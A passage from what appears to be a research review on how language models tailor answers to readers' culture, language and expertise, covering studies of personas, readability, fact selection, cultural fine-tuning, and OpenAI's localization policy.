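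The persona answers contained more positive and friendly words, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated them less formal, less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. One user's boyfriend answered every criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that the criticism wasn't an attack and was meant to help the relationship. When GPT-5.5 wrote in English as a Korean persona, it suggested a reply that ended with "we're not solving anything".

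The advice itself also differed. In a separate test, the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and finding a less confrontational approach. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time for the original English questions, 32.3% with the persona, and 28.8% in the other languages, so the persona reproduced only about a third of the shift. Won and Hu found the same pattern when they kept only the most accurately translated questions.

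As with taarof, the language of the prompt affected the models more than a label did. However, no native speakers rated the answers, so the study can't show that the Korean answer suits Koreans better. It also doesn't test the more detailed instructions that Tenzer and colleagues used.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, found that the prompt's language had a similar effect on workplace emails. They counted markers of indirectness and mitigation, such as apologies and polite request forms, in drafts by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models used more of these markers when prompted in Japanese than in English. GPT-5.5 used the fewest in both languages.

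The main experiment tested whether people correct a draft with the wrong tone. 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one without help, one from a direct AI draft, and one from an indirect draft full of apologies. The table shows how markers per 100 words changed from the unaided email.

| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
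|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | about 0.2 in size |
| American | about 0.5 in size | +4.90 |

Without AI, the Japanese participants used clearly more of these markers than the Americans. When given an AI draft, both groups largely adopted its style. On average, 87–95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one (87% against 90%), while the Americans kept about 94% of each.

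Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. This follows almost automatically from how much text people kept. If nine tenths of an email is the draft, the email will have the draft's style, and the change will be largest for writers whose own style was furthest from it. It is more useful to know that few people corrected the tone, even in their native language. The experiment may exaggerate the shifts, because the researchers chose the drafts with the strongest contrast and participants weren't writing to their real bosses. It also included only people who had asked for a draft both times, which was 97% of the Japanese participants but only 64% of the Americans. When people do use such drafts, a model's mistakes in tone will often reach the recipient.

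## Whether content fits the reader's level of knowledge

The right tone doesn't help readers who can't follow an answer, or who already know everything in it. If a child, a school student and a physicist each ask why the sky is blue, at least four things should differ between the answers, as in this invented example:

| | Child | School student | Physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Light", "air", "colours" | "Molecule" and "wavelength", with short definitions | "Rayleigh scattering", with no definition |
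| Number of facts | One or two | The main steps | The main steps and complications, such as why the sky isn't violet |
| Assumed knowledge | Has seen a rainbow | Light travels as a wave | Electromagnetism |
| Kind of explanation | A comparison with something familiar | Cause and effect in words | A law: scattering is proportional to 1/wavelength⁴ |

These changes can pull against each other. Defining "wavelength" makes the text easier for a student to follow, but it also makes it longer.

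### What readability formulas miss

Readability depends on vocabulary, on how well a text hangs together and on what the reader already knows, but *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) notes that simple formulas still dominate applied research. One of the most popular is Flesch Reading Ease:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A Flesch Reading Ease score of 90 to 100 corresponds to the fifth year of American schooling, and a score below 30 to a college graduate. The formula does not take meaning into account. "The curl of a gradient is zero" is a theorem from university calculus, but it has only seven words and ten syllables, so it scores 79, the level of a 12-year-old.

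Readability formulas can also rate a text as harder than readers find it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) describes a summary of a lung study that readers found fairly easy, at 4.05 out of 5, although most formulas put it at college level or higher. The summary mentions "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explains that this is a very serious lung disease. The formulas rate the text as harder because of the long words and don't account for the explanation.

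Across 60 summaries of scientific papers, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word, correlated at only 0.16 with readers' ratings. The best of eight formulas reached 0.37. Five language models acting as judges reached 0.45 to 0.56, although these figures come from the best of three prompts.

In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons people gave for judging 90 explanations to be at elementary, high-school or graduate level. The raters most often cited the wording. They also mentioned two things that readability formulas don't measure. They cited analogies as a sign of the elementary level, and for the higher levels they often considered where students would meet the topic, such as in an undergraduate chemistry class.

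These faults complicate early results on adaptation. Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Know Your Audience*, asked four models, all now obsolete, to answer 100 science questions for readers of various ages and education levels. Only about 15% of the answers fell within the recommended Flesch range. ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.3 for 11-year-olds and 17.5 for 22-to-23-year-olds, so by this measure it barely adapted. Yet a classifier trained on the models' answers distinguished those for children from those for adults with an F1 score of 0.95. The answers must have differed in some way that the formula missed, though the difference may have been as trivial as a greeting.

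### Explanations for three levels of education

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) combined automatic measures with two studies of human readers. They collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and had four models explain the answer to each one for a reader with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. The elementary-school reader is an adult with little schooling, so the results don't show how well models write for children.

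One of their measures was the share of explanations that describe a mechanism rather than a purpose. A plant sheds pollen because the tips of its anthers dry out (mechanism) and in order to reproduce (purpose). Earlier research had found that young children often favour explanations by purpose. These are the averages for GPT-4:

| Measure | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No level named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
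| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Explanations by mechanism | 55% | 57% | 64% | 59% |

Every measure changes in the expected direction from the elementary to the graduate explanations, but only slightly. On the Flesch scale, the average elementary explanation suits the last three years of high school, while the average high-school and graduate explanations both suit college students. When the prompt named no level, GPT-4's explanations were almost as short as those for elementary readers, but their vocabulary was closest to that of the high-school explanations.

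The first human study tested whether people could recognise the intended level. Participants acting as educators read GPT-4's explanations of 400 questions without knowing the intended level, and three people rated each explanation. The majority rating matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Raters judged most explanations to be at high-school level, including, for example, an elementary explanation of blood types that mentioned antigens. They placed a high-school explanation of why the brain has folds, which used the terms "sulci" and "gyri", at graduate level.

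For comparison, the researchers searched the web themselves for explanations of 40 questions, and raters recognised the intended level of 79% of these explanations. The comparison favours the web explanations over GPT-4's. The researchers took elementary explanations from a forum for simple answers and graduate ones from journals and research papers, so the style of the source may have revealed the level. They also agreed on the best text for each level, while GPT-4 had one attempt.

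The second study tested whether readers learned anything. Participants had little formal schooling, a high-school education, or a graduate degree in physics or psychology. Each first saw an explanation at a random level of difficulty and said whether it contained a new idea. If it didn't, the next explanation was harder. If it did, they said whether the idea connected with something they already knew, and if it didn't connect, the next explanation was easier. An explanation counted as informative only if it was both new and connected.

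Physics graduates found the graduate-level explanation informative for only 19% of the questions, even though the researchers had selected GPT-4 explanations that raters in the first study placed at the intended level. A text can therefore seem right for a group and still teach its members nothing new. One psychology graduate, for example, described a graduate-level explanation of why we sleep as common knowledge.

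This is partly because Joshi and colleagues had removed any questions that lay people couldn't answer with some outside help, which left little for an expert to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the texts from the web were informative about 20% more often (in relative terms) on the same questions. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and newer models may do better. Neither study measured accuracy, which can also fall when a prompt describes certain kinds of user.

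Participants' reports of what they learned are also weaker evidence than a test. In a randomised study by Google, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either an original text on a subject such as law or biomedicine or a version simplified by a model, then answered multiple-choice questions. Those who read the simplified version scored 3.9 percentage points higher. Models can therefore improve understanding, at least modestly, but the study didn't test versions written for different readers.

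Evidence on school grades is more limited. *EduAdapt* (2025) tested open models on nearly 48,000 science questions and answers labelled by grade. Even the larger models struggled to write suitable answers for grades 1 to 5. Fine-tuning may help. *Classroom AI* (2026) trained models for specific grades and reports that its measures of difficulty agreed with the perceptions of 208 participants. However, a text of the right difficulty may still teach a pupil nothing new.

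### Five levels of expertise

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested finer distinctions with more recent models. They took 98 scientific questions with reports written by experts. From each report, a model had to write five versions, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Three measures were supposed to rise at each of the four steps:

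- jargon: the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones
- information: the separate facts that GPT-4.1 found in the text
- length: the number of characters

The table below shows the percentage of questions for which each measure rose at all four steps. The last column shows the results when the test was repeated with readers whose levels were further apart: a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert.

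| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three | All three, wider spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning first | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% | 16% |

Length rose reliably, but jargon and information didn't. With the wider spacing, the best jargon score increased from 46% to 80%, while information improved less and never exceeded 51%. Panigrahi and August call that 51% close to chance, which is too harsh, because if the five versions were in random order, a measure would rise at all four steps only once in 120 attempts. The models clearly distinguish between readers, but not dependably enough for a user who expects each version to be harder than the last.

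Most failures to increase jargon with the reader's expertise came at the later steps, between more senior readers. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for the junior PhD student than for the college student 95% of the time, but more for the senior researcher than for the postdoctoral researcher only 28% of the time. That is below the chance rate of about 50% for a single step, and the senior researcher's version was usually the plainer of the two.

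Neighbouring expert levels are hard to separate because the labels give a model little information. College and PhD students know different terms, but postdoctoral and senior researchers in the same field share a vocabulary, and a model can't tell from their job titles which facts only one of them has learned. All five versions also had to come from the same report, so once the third contained most of the report's terms and facts, the model had little left to add. The jargon measure may exaggerate the failure because it treats all words outside its list alike, so replacing a fairly difficult term with a very difficult one doesn't raise the score.

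Length is a poor substitute for the other two measures because simplifying often takes more words. In one case, Claude's fourth version was longer than its third but had less jargon and less information, because it used the extra words to explain "meta-reason" in plain language. A program that checked only length would wrongly classify the fourth version as suited to a more expert reader than the third.

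Length can mislead human raters too. Belem and colleagues found that the word count of GPT-4's explanations from *ELI-WHY* had a correlation of 0.46 with the level people assigned to them, compared with an absolute correlation of 0.35 for Flesch Reading Ease. For explanations that people had collected from the web, the correlation with word count was only 0.15. GPT-4 writes more for more educated readers, and raters may have learned to use this as a clue.

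Career stage is also only a proxy for knowledge, as country is for culture. A senior biologist reading about photonics may want the version for college students. Panigrahi and August had 16 people, mostly from research and STEM backgrounds, explore topics they knew little about, using a slider to choose among the five versions. Thirteen liked having the choice, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. When using an ordinary chatbot, seven described the level they wanted in follow-up prompts. Letting readers like these set the level themselves may work better than giving the model a more accurate label.

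### Choosing which facts to keep

Controlling jargon and length does not settle which facts a reader needs. In *X+Slides*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat adaptation as a problem of selecting facts. Their benchmark tests systems that turn a long document into slides for specialists, learners or decision makers. A model extracted 8,133 facts from documents on 113 topics, each as a question with its answer and a supporting passage. For a paper on human damage to the oceans, the questions include what percentage of the ocean shows a growing impact and why the researchers took logarithms of their data.

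Another model then gave every fact j a weight wⱼ from 0 to 1 for each audience, according to how much that audience needs it. The main score counts only facts with a weight of at least 0.7:

coverage = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the slides contain the right answer and 0 otherwise. All three audiences share the same list of facts, so only the weights differ.

| System and audience | Coverage, no audience named | Coverage, audience named |
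|---|---|---|
| DeepPresenter, specialists | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| DeepPresenter, learners | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DeepPresenter, decision makers | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SlideTailor, specialists | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| SlideTailor, learners | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| SlideTailor, decision makers | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Naming the audience helped in every row, although DeepPresenter's gain for decision makers could be due to chance. The amount of useful information per slide rose as well, so the slides weren't simply longer. The share of claims that the source supported stayed at 82–85%. On a smaller set of 20 topics, naming the audience made Google's NotebookLM cover more for specialists but less for the other two audiences.

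Better coverage could mean that a system chose facts for the particular audience, or just that it made better slides. To find out which, Chen and colleagues scored the slides DeepPresenter made for each audience against the needs of all three audiences.

| Slides made for | Coverage for specialists | Coverage for learners | Coverage for decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.639 |
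| Learners | 0.543 | 0.685 | 0.669 |
| Decision makers | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.637 |

The paper reports a clear advantage for the decision-maker prompt, because its slides scored higher for decision makers than they did on average for the other two audiences. But the facts that specialists need are harder to cover in any slides, which lowers that average. A fairer comparison scores all three sets of slides on the needs of the same audience. By that standard, the slides for learners were the best for every audience, and those for decision makers were the worst even for decision makers. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that DeepPresenter chose facts to suit each audience. Any description of an audience may just have made it work more carefully, as the personas probably did for Llama on the Igbo questions.

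Coverage also depends on other parts of the prompt. When the researchers deleted the description of the occasion, such as an academic talk, but kept the audience, DeepPresenter's coverage on 20 topics rose by 0.24 to 0.38, several times the effect of naming an audience, but the share of supported claims fell by 6 to 11 points. Because a model set the weights, the score measures agreement with that model's estimate of what a specialist needs. No specialists, learners or decision makers judged the slides.

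### Checking fit and fidelity together

Selecting and rewording facts for a reader creates chances to distort them. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system called XstrAI that checks for this while it writes. It explains predictions of diabetes and stroke risk to patients, clinicians and data scientists. The evidence is a set of SHAP values, which measure how far each factor, such as age or body mass index, pushed a prediction up or down. The system works in four steps:

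1. A program records the prediction, the patient's data and the SHAP values on a card, which is the same for all three audiences.
2. One language model plans the explanation for the intended reader, including the order of the factors and the tone.
3. A second writes the text from the card and the plan.
4. A third checks the text against the card, looks for unsupported medical claims or advice, and judges whether the text suits the reader. If it fails, the system revises it, at most twice.

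In one case, a draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had lowered the prediction. The reviewing model detected the mistake and sent the draft back.

In XstrAI, three model judges received the versions for the three audiences in random order and matched each one to its intended reader. People may find this harder. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), participants read explanations of automated plans and guessed whether each was for an AI expert, a domain expert or a non-expert. In a construction example, they guessed correctly for 37% to 55% of the explanations, depending on the audience. The model judges also had an easier task, because they knew that each set contained one text per audience.

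The judges also ranked XstrAI's texts against those of simpler systems. They preferred XstrAI's texts for patients and clinicians, but their agreement on the texts for clinicians was poor. For data scientists, a single prompt that named the reader did better, probably because these readers want all the numbers and one prompt is enough to get them. Fifteen people then rated texts written for their own group. Clinicians rated the texts 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness and patients rated them 3.5, but they saw only XstrAI's texts, so the ratings aren't evidence that its extra steps helped.

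The patient texts also show how adaptation can conflict with fidelity. A second model tried to recover from each text whether a factor had raised or lowered the predicted risk. It succeeded for 70% of the factors in XstrAI's patient texts, compared with 99% in those from a single prompt, even though only XstrAI checked the direction. Some of the failures may reflect errors in the texts, but vague wording could also explain them, because XstrAI left out all numbers for patients. It also moved factors that patients can change, such as body mass index, above others, such as age. This may help patients decide what to do, but a patient who reads about body mass index first could wrongly conclude that it mattered most to the prediction.

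## Side effects of cultural fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one audience can make it worse for others. Some of the damage is general, such as lower mathematics scores after training on cultural data, and some comes from interference between cultures. Fine-tuning can also make conditioning itself less effective. A model trained to favour one culture's values may stop following instructions to take a different view, and it may no longer reflect the variety of opinion within a culture.

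### Training towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured the loss of steerability in a controlled experiment. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a Hofstede dimension. One uncertainty-avoidance question is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end of one dimension at a time, which gave 12 trained versions of each model. For testing, they held out every question about work and family, plus a third of the rest.

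They tested the models in three ways:

- default: the model answers with no viewpoint named
- steering: the prompt describes one end of the dimension, such as individual autonomy, and tells the model to answer accordingly
- recognition: the prompt gives the same description and asks which of the two answers fits it

For steering and recognition, a model succeeds on a question only if it answers correctly for both ends. A model that picks at random would succeed 25% of the time, and one that always picks the same answer would never succeed. The table gives Llama-3.1's averages after supervised fine-tuning.

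| Test on new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises the answer that fits either side | 76% | 11% |

The 50% is an average over training in both directions. Most of the loss came early, and steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The loss also spread to topics outside the training data. On questions about work and family, steerability was about 1% and recognition 11–12%, so the model had learned a general preference, not just a set of answers. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also became harder to steer.

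The loss was much smaller when Llama-3.1 answered in its own words. A model judge rated these replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the side being scored. By default, the average score for the trained side rose from 4.0 to 6.1, although the training had used only multiple-choice questions. When the prompt told the model to argue for the opposite side, the average score for that side fell from 6.3 to 5.1. The model therefore still argued for the opposite side on average, though it almost never picked that side's answer from a list. For a chatbot that writes advice, the 0.9% figure overstates the damage.

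### Failing to recognise the other side

A model might fail to take the other side because it no longer recognises that side's answer, or because it recognises the answer but refuses to give it. Dierking and colleagues found that on most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise which answer belonged to which side. Refusal could explain only the smaller set of questions where the model recognised both answers but didn't follow the instruction.

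They then tried to repair the 12 trained Llama models by fine-tuning them only on recognition questions, which contained no instruction to adopt a view. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still picked the trained side by default 90% of the time. In free-form answers, the score for following instructions reached 6.6, above the original 6.3. But the model trained towards short-term orientation picked that side by default only 35% of the time after the repair, and one model gave valid free-form answers to only 21% of the prompts.

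"Recognition failure" may be a misleading name for this result. The trained models scored 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so they were probably giving the trained answer whatever the prompt asked. If so, they had learned to ignore the description rather than forgotten what it meant. The free-form results and the quick repair both support this explanation. One-sided training never required the models to use such a description, but the recognition questions do, because they pair each question with both descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that part of the recovery may reflect practice with the format, since the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly.

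Steering doesn't strictly require recognition. Before training, Llama-3.1 could be steered on 88% of the questions but recognised both answers on only 76%, so steering must have worked on at least half of the questions where it didn't recognise both. A smaller experiment used political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Training towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still helped, bringing steerability to 66%.

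### How a small preference becomes a near-certainty

In RLHF, a slight difference in reward can be enough to make one view dominate. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of a reply is

p_trained(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

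Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. Training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(0.1β). At β = 10 this factor is about 2.7, so the split becomes 73% to 27%. At β = 50 it is about 148, and the split becomes 99% to 1%. A gap of 0.1 is realistic, since typical gaps in the reward models that Dierking and colleagues trained on one-sided preferences ranged from 0.08 to 0.50.

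A minority view can disappear in the same way. At β = 1,000, Llama-3.1 picked one side by default 92% of the time when the preference data favoured that side on every question, and 93% of the time when the data favoured it on only 75% of the questions. The reward model had extended the majority preference to nearly every question, so the policy received no signal from the minority preference in the remaining quarter. With a 55% majority, the model still picked the majority side 70% of the time.

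The formula explains the default but not the loss of steerability. It applies to each request separately, and adding an instruction to take the other side turns a question into a different request. Steerability falls because the same weights produce both replies, and the size of the drop depends on the training. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini almost always picked the trained side by default at every strength tested, but it remained steerable on more than 80% of the questions at β = 0.5, compared with less than 25% at β = 20. A developer may therefore be able to change a model's default with little loss of steerability by using weaker training. The results were mixed for RLHF on Llama-3.1. Steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster at higher β, but in free-form answers the weakly trained models ended up the least steerable.

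### Training towards a chosen mix of views

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to use rewards without letting one view take over. The developer chooses a target q, which states how often each view should appear, and training maximises

average reward − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p_base) − (1/η) · KL(P ‖ q)

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another, P is the model's actual mix of views, and a smaller η enforces the target more strictly. The researchers prove that, at the optimum, the share of view s is

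P(s) ∝ P_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

P_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. The target changes how often each view appears but not which replies are most likely within a view. In the example above, a 50–50 target with η = 1 would turn the 99–1 split at β = 50 into about 52–48. Raising β further would hardly change the new split.

The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One model judge decides which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another places each sampled reply on a seven-point scale between the dimension's two ends. Training then rewards replies whose position is too rare relative to the target distribution and penalises those whose position is too common. The researchers tried it twice on a Llama 3 model, rewarding one end of one dimension while setting a target for another.

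| Rewarded side | Default probability of that side | Dimension with a target | Distance from target (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 43% → 97% | Power distance | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% → 91% | Individualism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

In both runs, the model moved towards both the reward and the target. The improvement on individualism came mainly from a drop in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. Neither run had a control with the same reward but no target, so it is hard to tell how much the target contributed. The method also pools replies across all relevant prompts, so a model could meet a 50–50 target by always taking the individualist side on questions about school and the collectivist side on questions about family. The experiments didn't test steerability, so for now the method is a remedy only for one-sided defaults.

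### Losing variety within and between cultures

A model can lose the variety among people of one culture, the differences between cultures, or both. In this invented example, people in two countries say whether they agree with a statement:

| Who answers | Country A agrees | Country B agrees | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | |
| Model 1 | 100% | 0% | No variety within a country; exaggerated difference |
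| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | No difference between countries |
| Model 3 | 100% | 100% | No variety and no difference |

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, report that fine-tuning on survey answers pushes models towards the pattern of Model 3. They took 31 World Values Survey questions and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. The model under test received each respondent's country, region, age, sex, education, class and marital status, and answered in that person's place. For questions with k ordered options, the similarity of answers a and b is

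S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1)

For other questions, the similarity S is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average S between the model's answer and the real respondent's. Diversity is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers for two people from different countries. Both averages are multiplied by 100.

The researchers fine-tuned six models on the answers of 20 other people per country, once with all 14 countries and once without the United States and Australia. Alignment rose in every case, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply. Diversity among the real respondents was 37.9.

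| Model | Diversity before | After, all countries | After, without US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

People used an average of 3.6 different options per question. The original models used 2.1 to 2.7, and the fine-tuned ones only 1.1 to 1.7.

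Some of this collapse is hard to avoid because the test always used the model's most probable answer. Suppose 60% of Nigerians and 55% of Uruguayans choose the same option. A model that learned both figures exactly would still give that option for everyone, and its diversity would be zero. Since most variation in values lies within countries, this must happen often. Fine-tuning did change something, since the original models were tested the same way, but sampling many answers per person would better show how much variety was left.

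The test set-up can't explain every result. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents answered "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. A model that had learned how often people gave each answer would have picked "somewhat". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models settle on a middle option because it is never far from anyone's answer.

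They also warn that fine-tuning marginalises minorities, citing the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. But when the training data included all 14 countries, the match for such groups improved in three of the six models. It worsened in all six only when the data left out the United States and Australia. The evidence of harm to such groups is therefore mixed, though Qwen2.5's match fell sharply with the full data, from 51.5 to 37.6.

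### Caricature in personas

Prompts can also make a model exaggerate a group's traits, even without cultural fine-tuning. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call a simulated reply a caricature if a classifier can distinguish it from the reply of an unspecified "person" and the reply emphasises the persona's typical features at the expense of the topic. They measured this emphasis on a scale where 0 is a typical comment on the topic by a "person" and 1 is what the persona writes when given no topic.

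In a test of GPT-4 with 15 personas, mostly defined by race, gender, age or politics, exaggeration in forum comments was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the nonbinary persona wrote about identity. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. A more specific question may therefore reduce caricature, perhaps because it gives the model something to write about besides the persona.

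Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States from 16 demographic groups. In 100 replies per question, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions, and nearly every model's replies were less varied than people's for every group. Models also often resembled outsiders imitating a group more than its own members. For example, speaking as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 began its opinion on immigration by explaining that it couldn't see images of the border. Raising the temperature to 1.4, which makes word choice more random, made GPT-4's text incoherent, but its replies were still less varied in meaning than people's.

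More recent studies disagree about whether simulated answers vary too little within groups or between them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found caricature, meaning that group membership predicted simulated answers too strongly. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' real attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' simulated answers. Country also predicted answers too strongly on nearly all the World Values Survey questions tested with two Claude models and a large Llama. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found the reverse, with simulated answers varying too much within groups and too little between them. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) treats flattening and caricature as opposing distortions, and notes that personas don't reliably remove either. A developer who corrects for one without checking could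 make the other worse.

More detail about the user doesn't necessarily help. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. The profiles improved the match with respondents' answers for five models, but only slightly for GPT-5.1, whose average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.61. For 81% of the respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the centre of their demographic group than the respondents' own answers were. The figure is about 50% when respondents are compared with others from the same group instead of with the model.

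Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but good predictions from little information would show the same pattern. If a model is given only someone's age, education and region, the safest guess is near the middle of the group. Replacing the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments lowered the 81% to 32%. But GPT-5.1's correlation with people's answers also fell, to 0.54–0.57, below the result with no information at all, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that the model had begun to treat people as individuals.

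### Training on the full range of answers

Post-training is a more likely cause of flattening than the training objective, which Wang and colleagues blame. They argue that the objective rewards the most likely text, but a model does best on the standard objective when its probabilities match the real frequencies, not when it always gives the most common answer. All four of their models had been through post-training.

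*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks where the right output depends on new information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, instruction tuning helped more often than it hurt.

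Their alternative, Spectrum Tuning, starts from the pretrained model and uses data from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys and random draws from known distributions. Each training example has a task description followed by many outputs from the same person or source, in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first one, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers. With each later output, it learns to adjust its predictions to the outputs it has already seen. The description is missing from 20% of the examples.

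The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B on data sources not in the training set. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last row gives the distance between the model's probabilities and people's answers in GlobalOQA, a collection of international opinion questions.

| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting a person's World Values Survey answers | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
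| Calibration error on these answers | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Distance from people's answers in GlobalOQA | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |

The three versions are almost equally accurate, but the instruction-tuned one assigns far too much probability to its guesses. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, Spectrum Tuning matched real distributions better than the pretrained model in 10 and worse in 1. It also increased variety in tasks with many valid answers. In 100 attempts without examples, Gemma gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 5 or 6 after ordinary instruction tuning.

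Most of the benefit of spectrum tuning comes from avoiding the damage of instruction tuning, since the pretrained models were already nearly as good at adjusting to new information. But spectrum-tuned models did worse than instruction-tuned ones on general ability tests and often broke exact requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for chat and for representing a range of views. In the World Values Survey test, the models received up to 21 of a person's earlier answers, far more information than a chatbot usually has about its user's values.

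## Which parts of an answer should change with the audience

A developer would have to decide which parts of an answer the stated context should change even if the model followed every context perfectly. Hardly anyone objects to giving a French reader a temperature in Celsius, but many people would object to giving that reader a different account of a war.

### OpenAI's rules for localization

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out its policy on national versions of ChatGPT. Localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, each affected reply must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. Replies must also identify anything added.

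The policy builds on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that OpenAI trains its models to follow. The Model Spec's "red-line principles" apply to every deployment, but several related commitments are binding only in products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers.

| Commitment | ChatGPT for the public | Organisations' ChatGPT accounts and other developers' products |
|---|---|---|
| No severe harm, mass surveillance or manipulation; protection of privacy | Required | Required |
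| Easy access to safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
| Localization can't override binding rules, such as objectivity | Required, except where the law demands otherwise | Encouraged |
| Openness about important rules and changes to them | Required | Encouraged |

The Model Spec also ranks its rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the highest, called root rules, but even hints in the conversation can override the lowest, called guidelines. Unless a law requires more, localization of ChatGPT may override only guidelines. The objectivity rule ranks above guidelines, but the rule that no topic is off limits is itself a guideline, so localization may override it. In one example of breaking that rule, a reply to a question about Tiananmen Square describes the square's parades and monuments but leaves out the 1989 massacre.

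Read literally, the October 2025 Model Spec would let a localized ChatGPT drop this rule even where no law requires it to. A reply that did so would probably still break a higher-ranked rule against deliberately withholding facts that would change the user's understanding, so this rule's low rank may matter little. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention localization.

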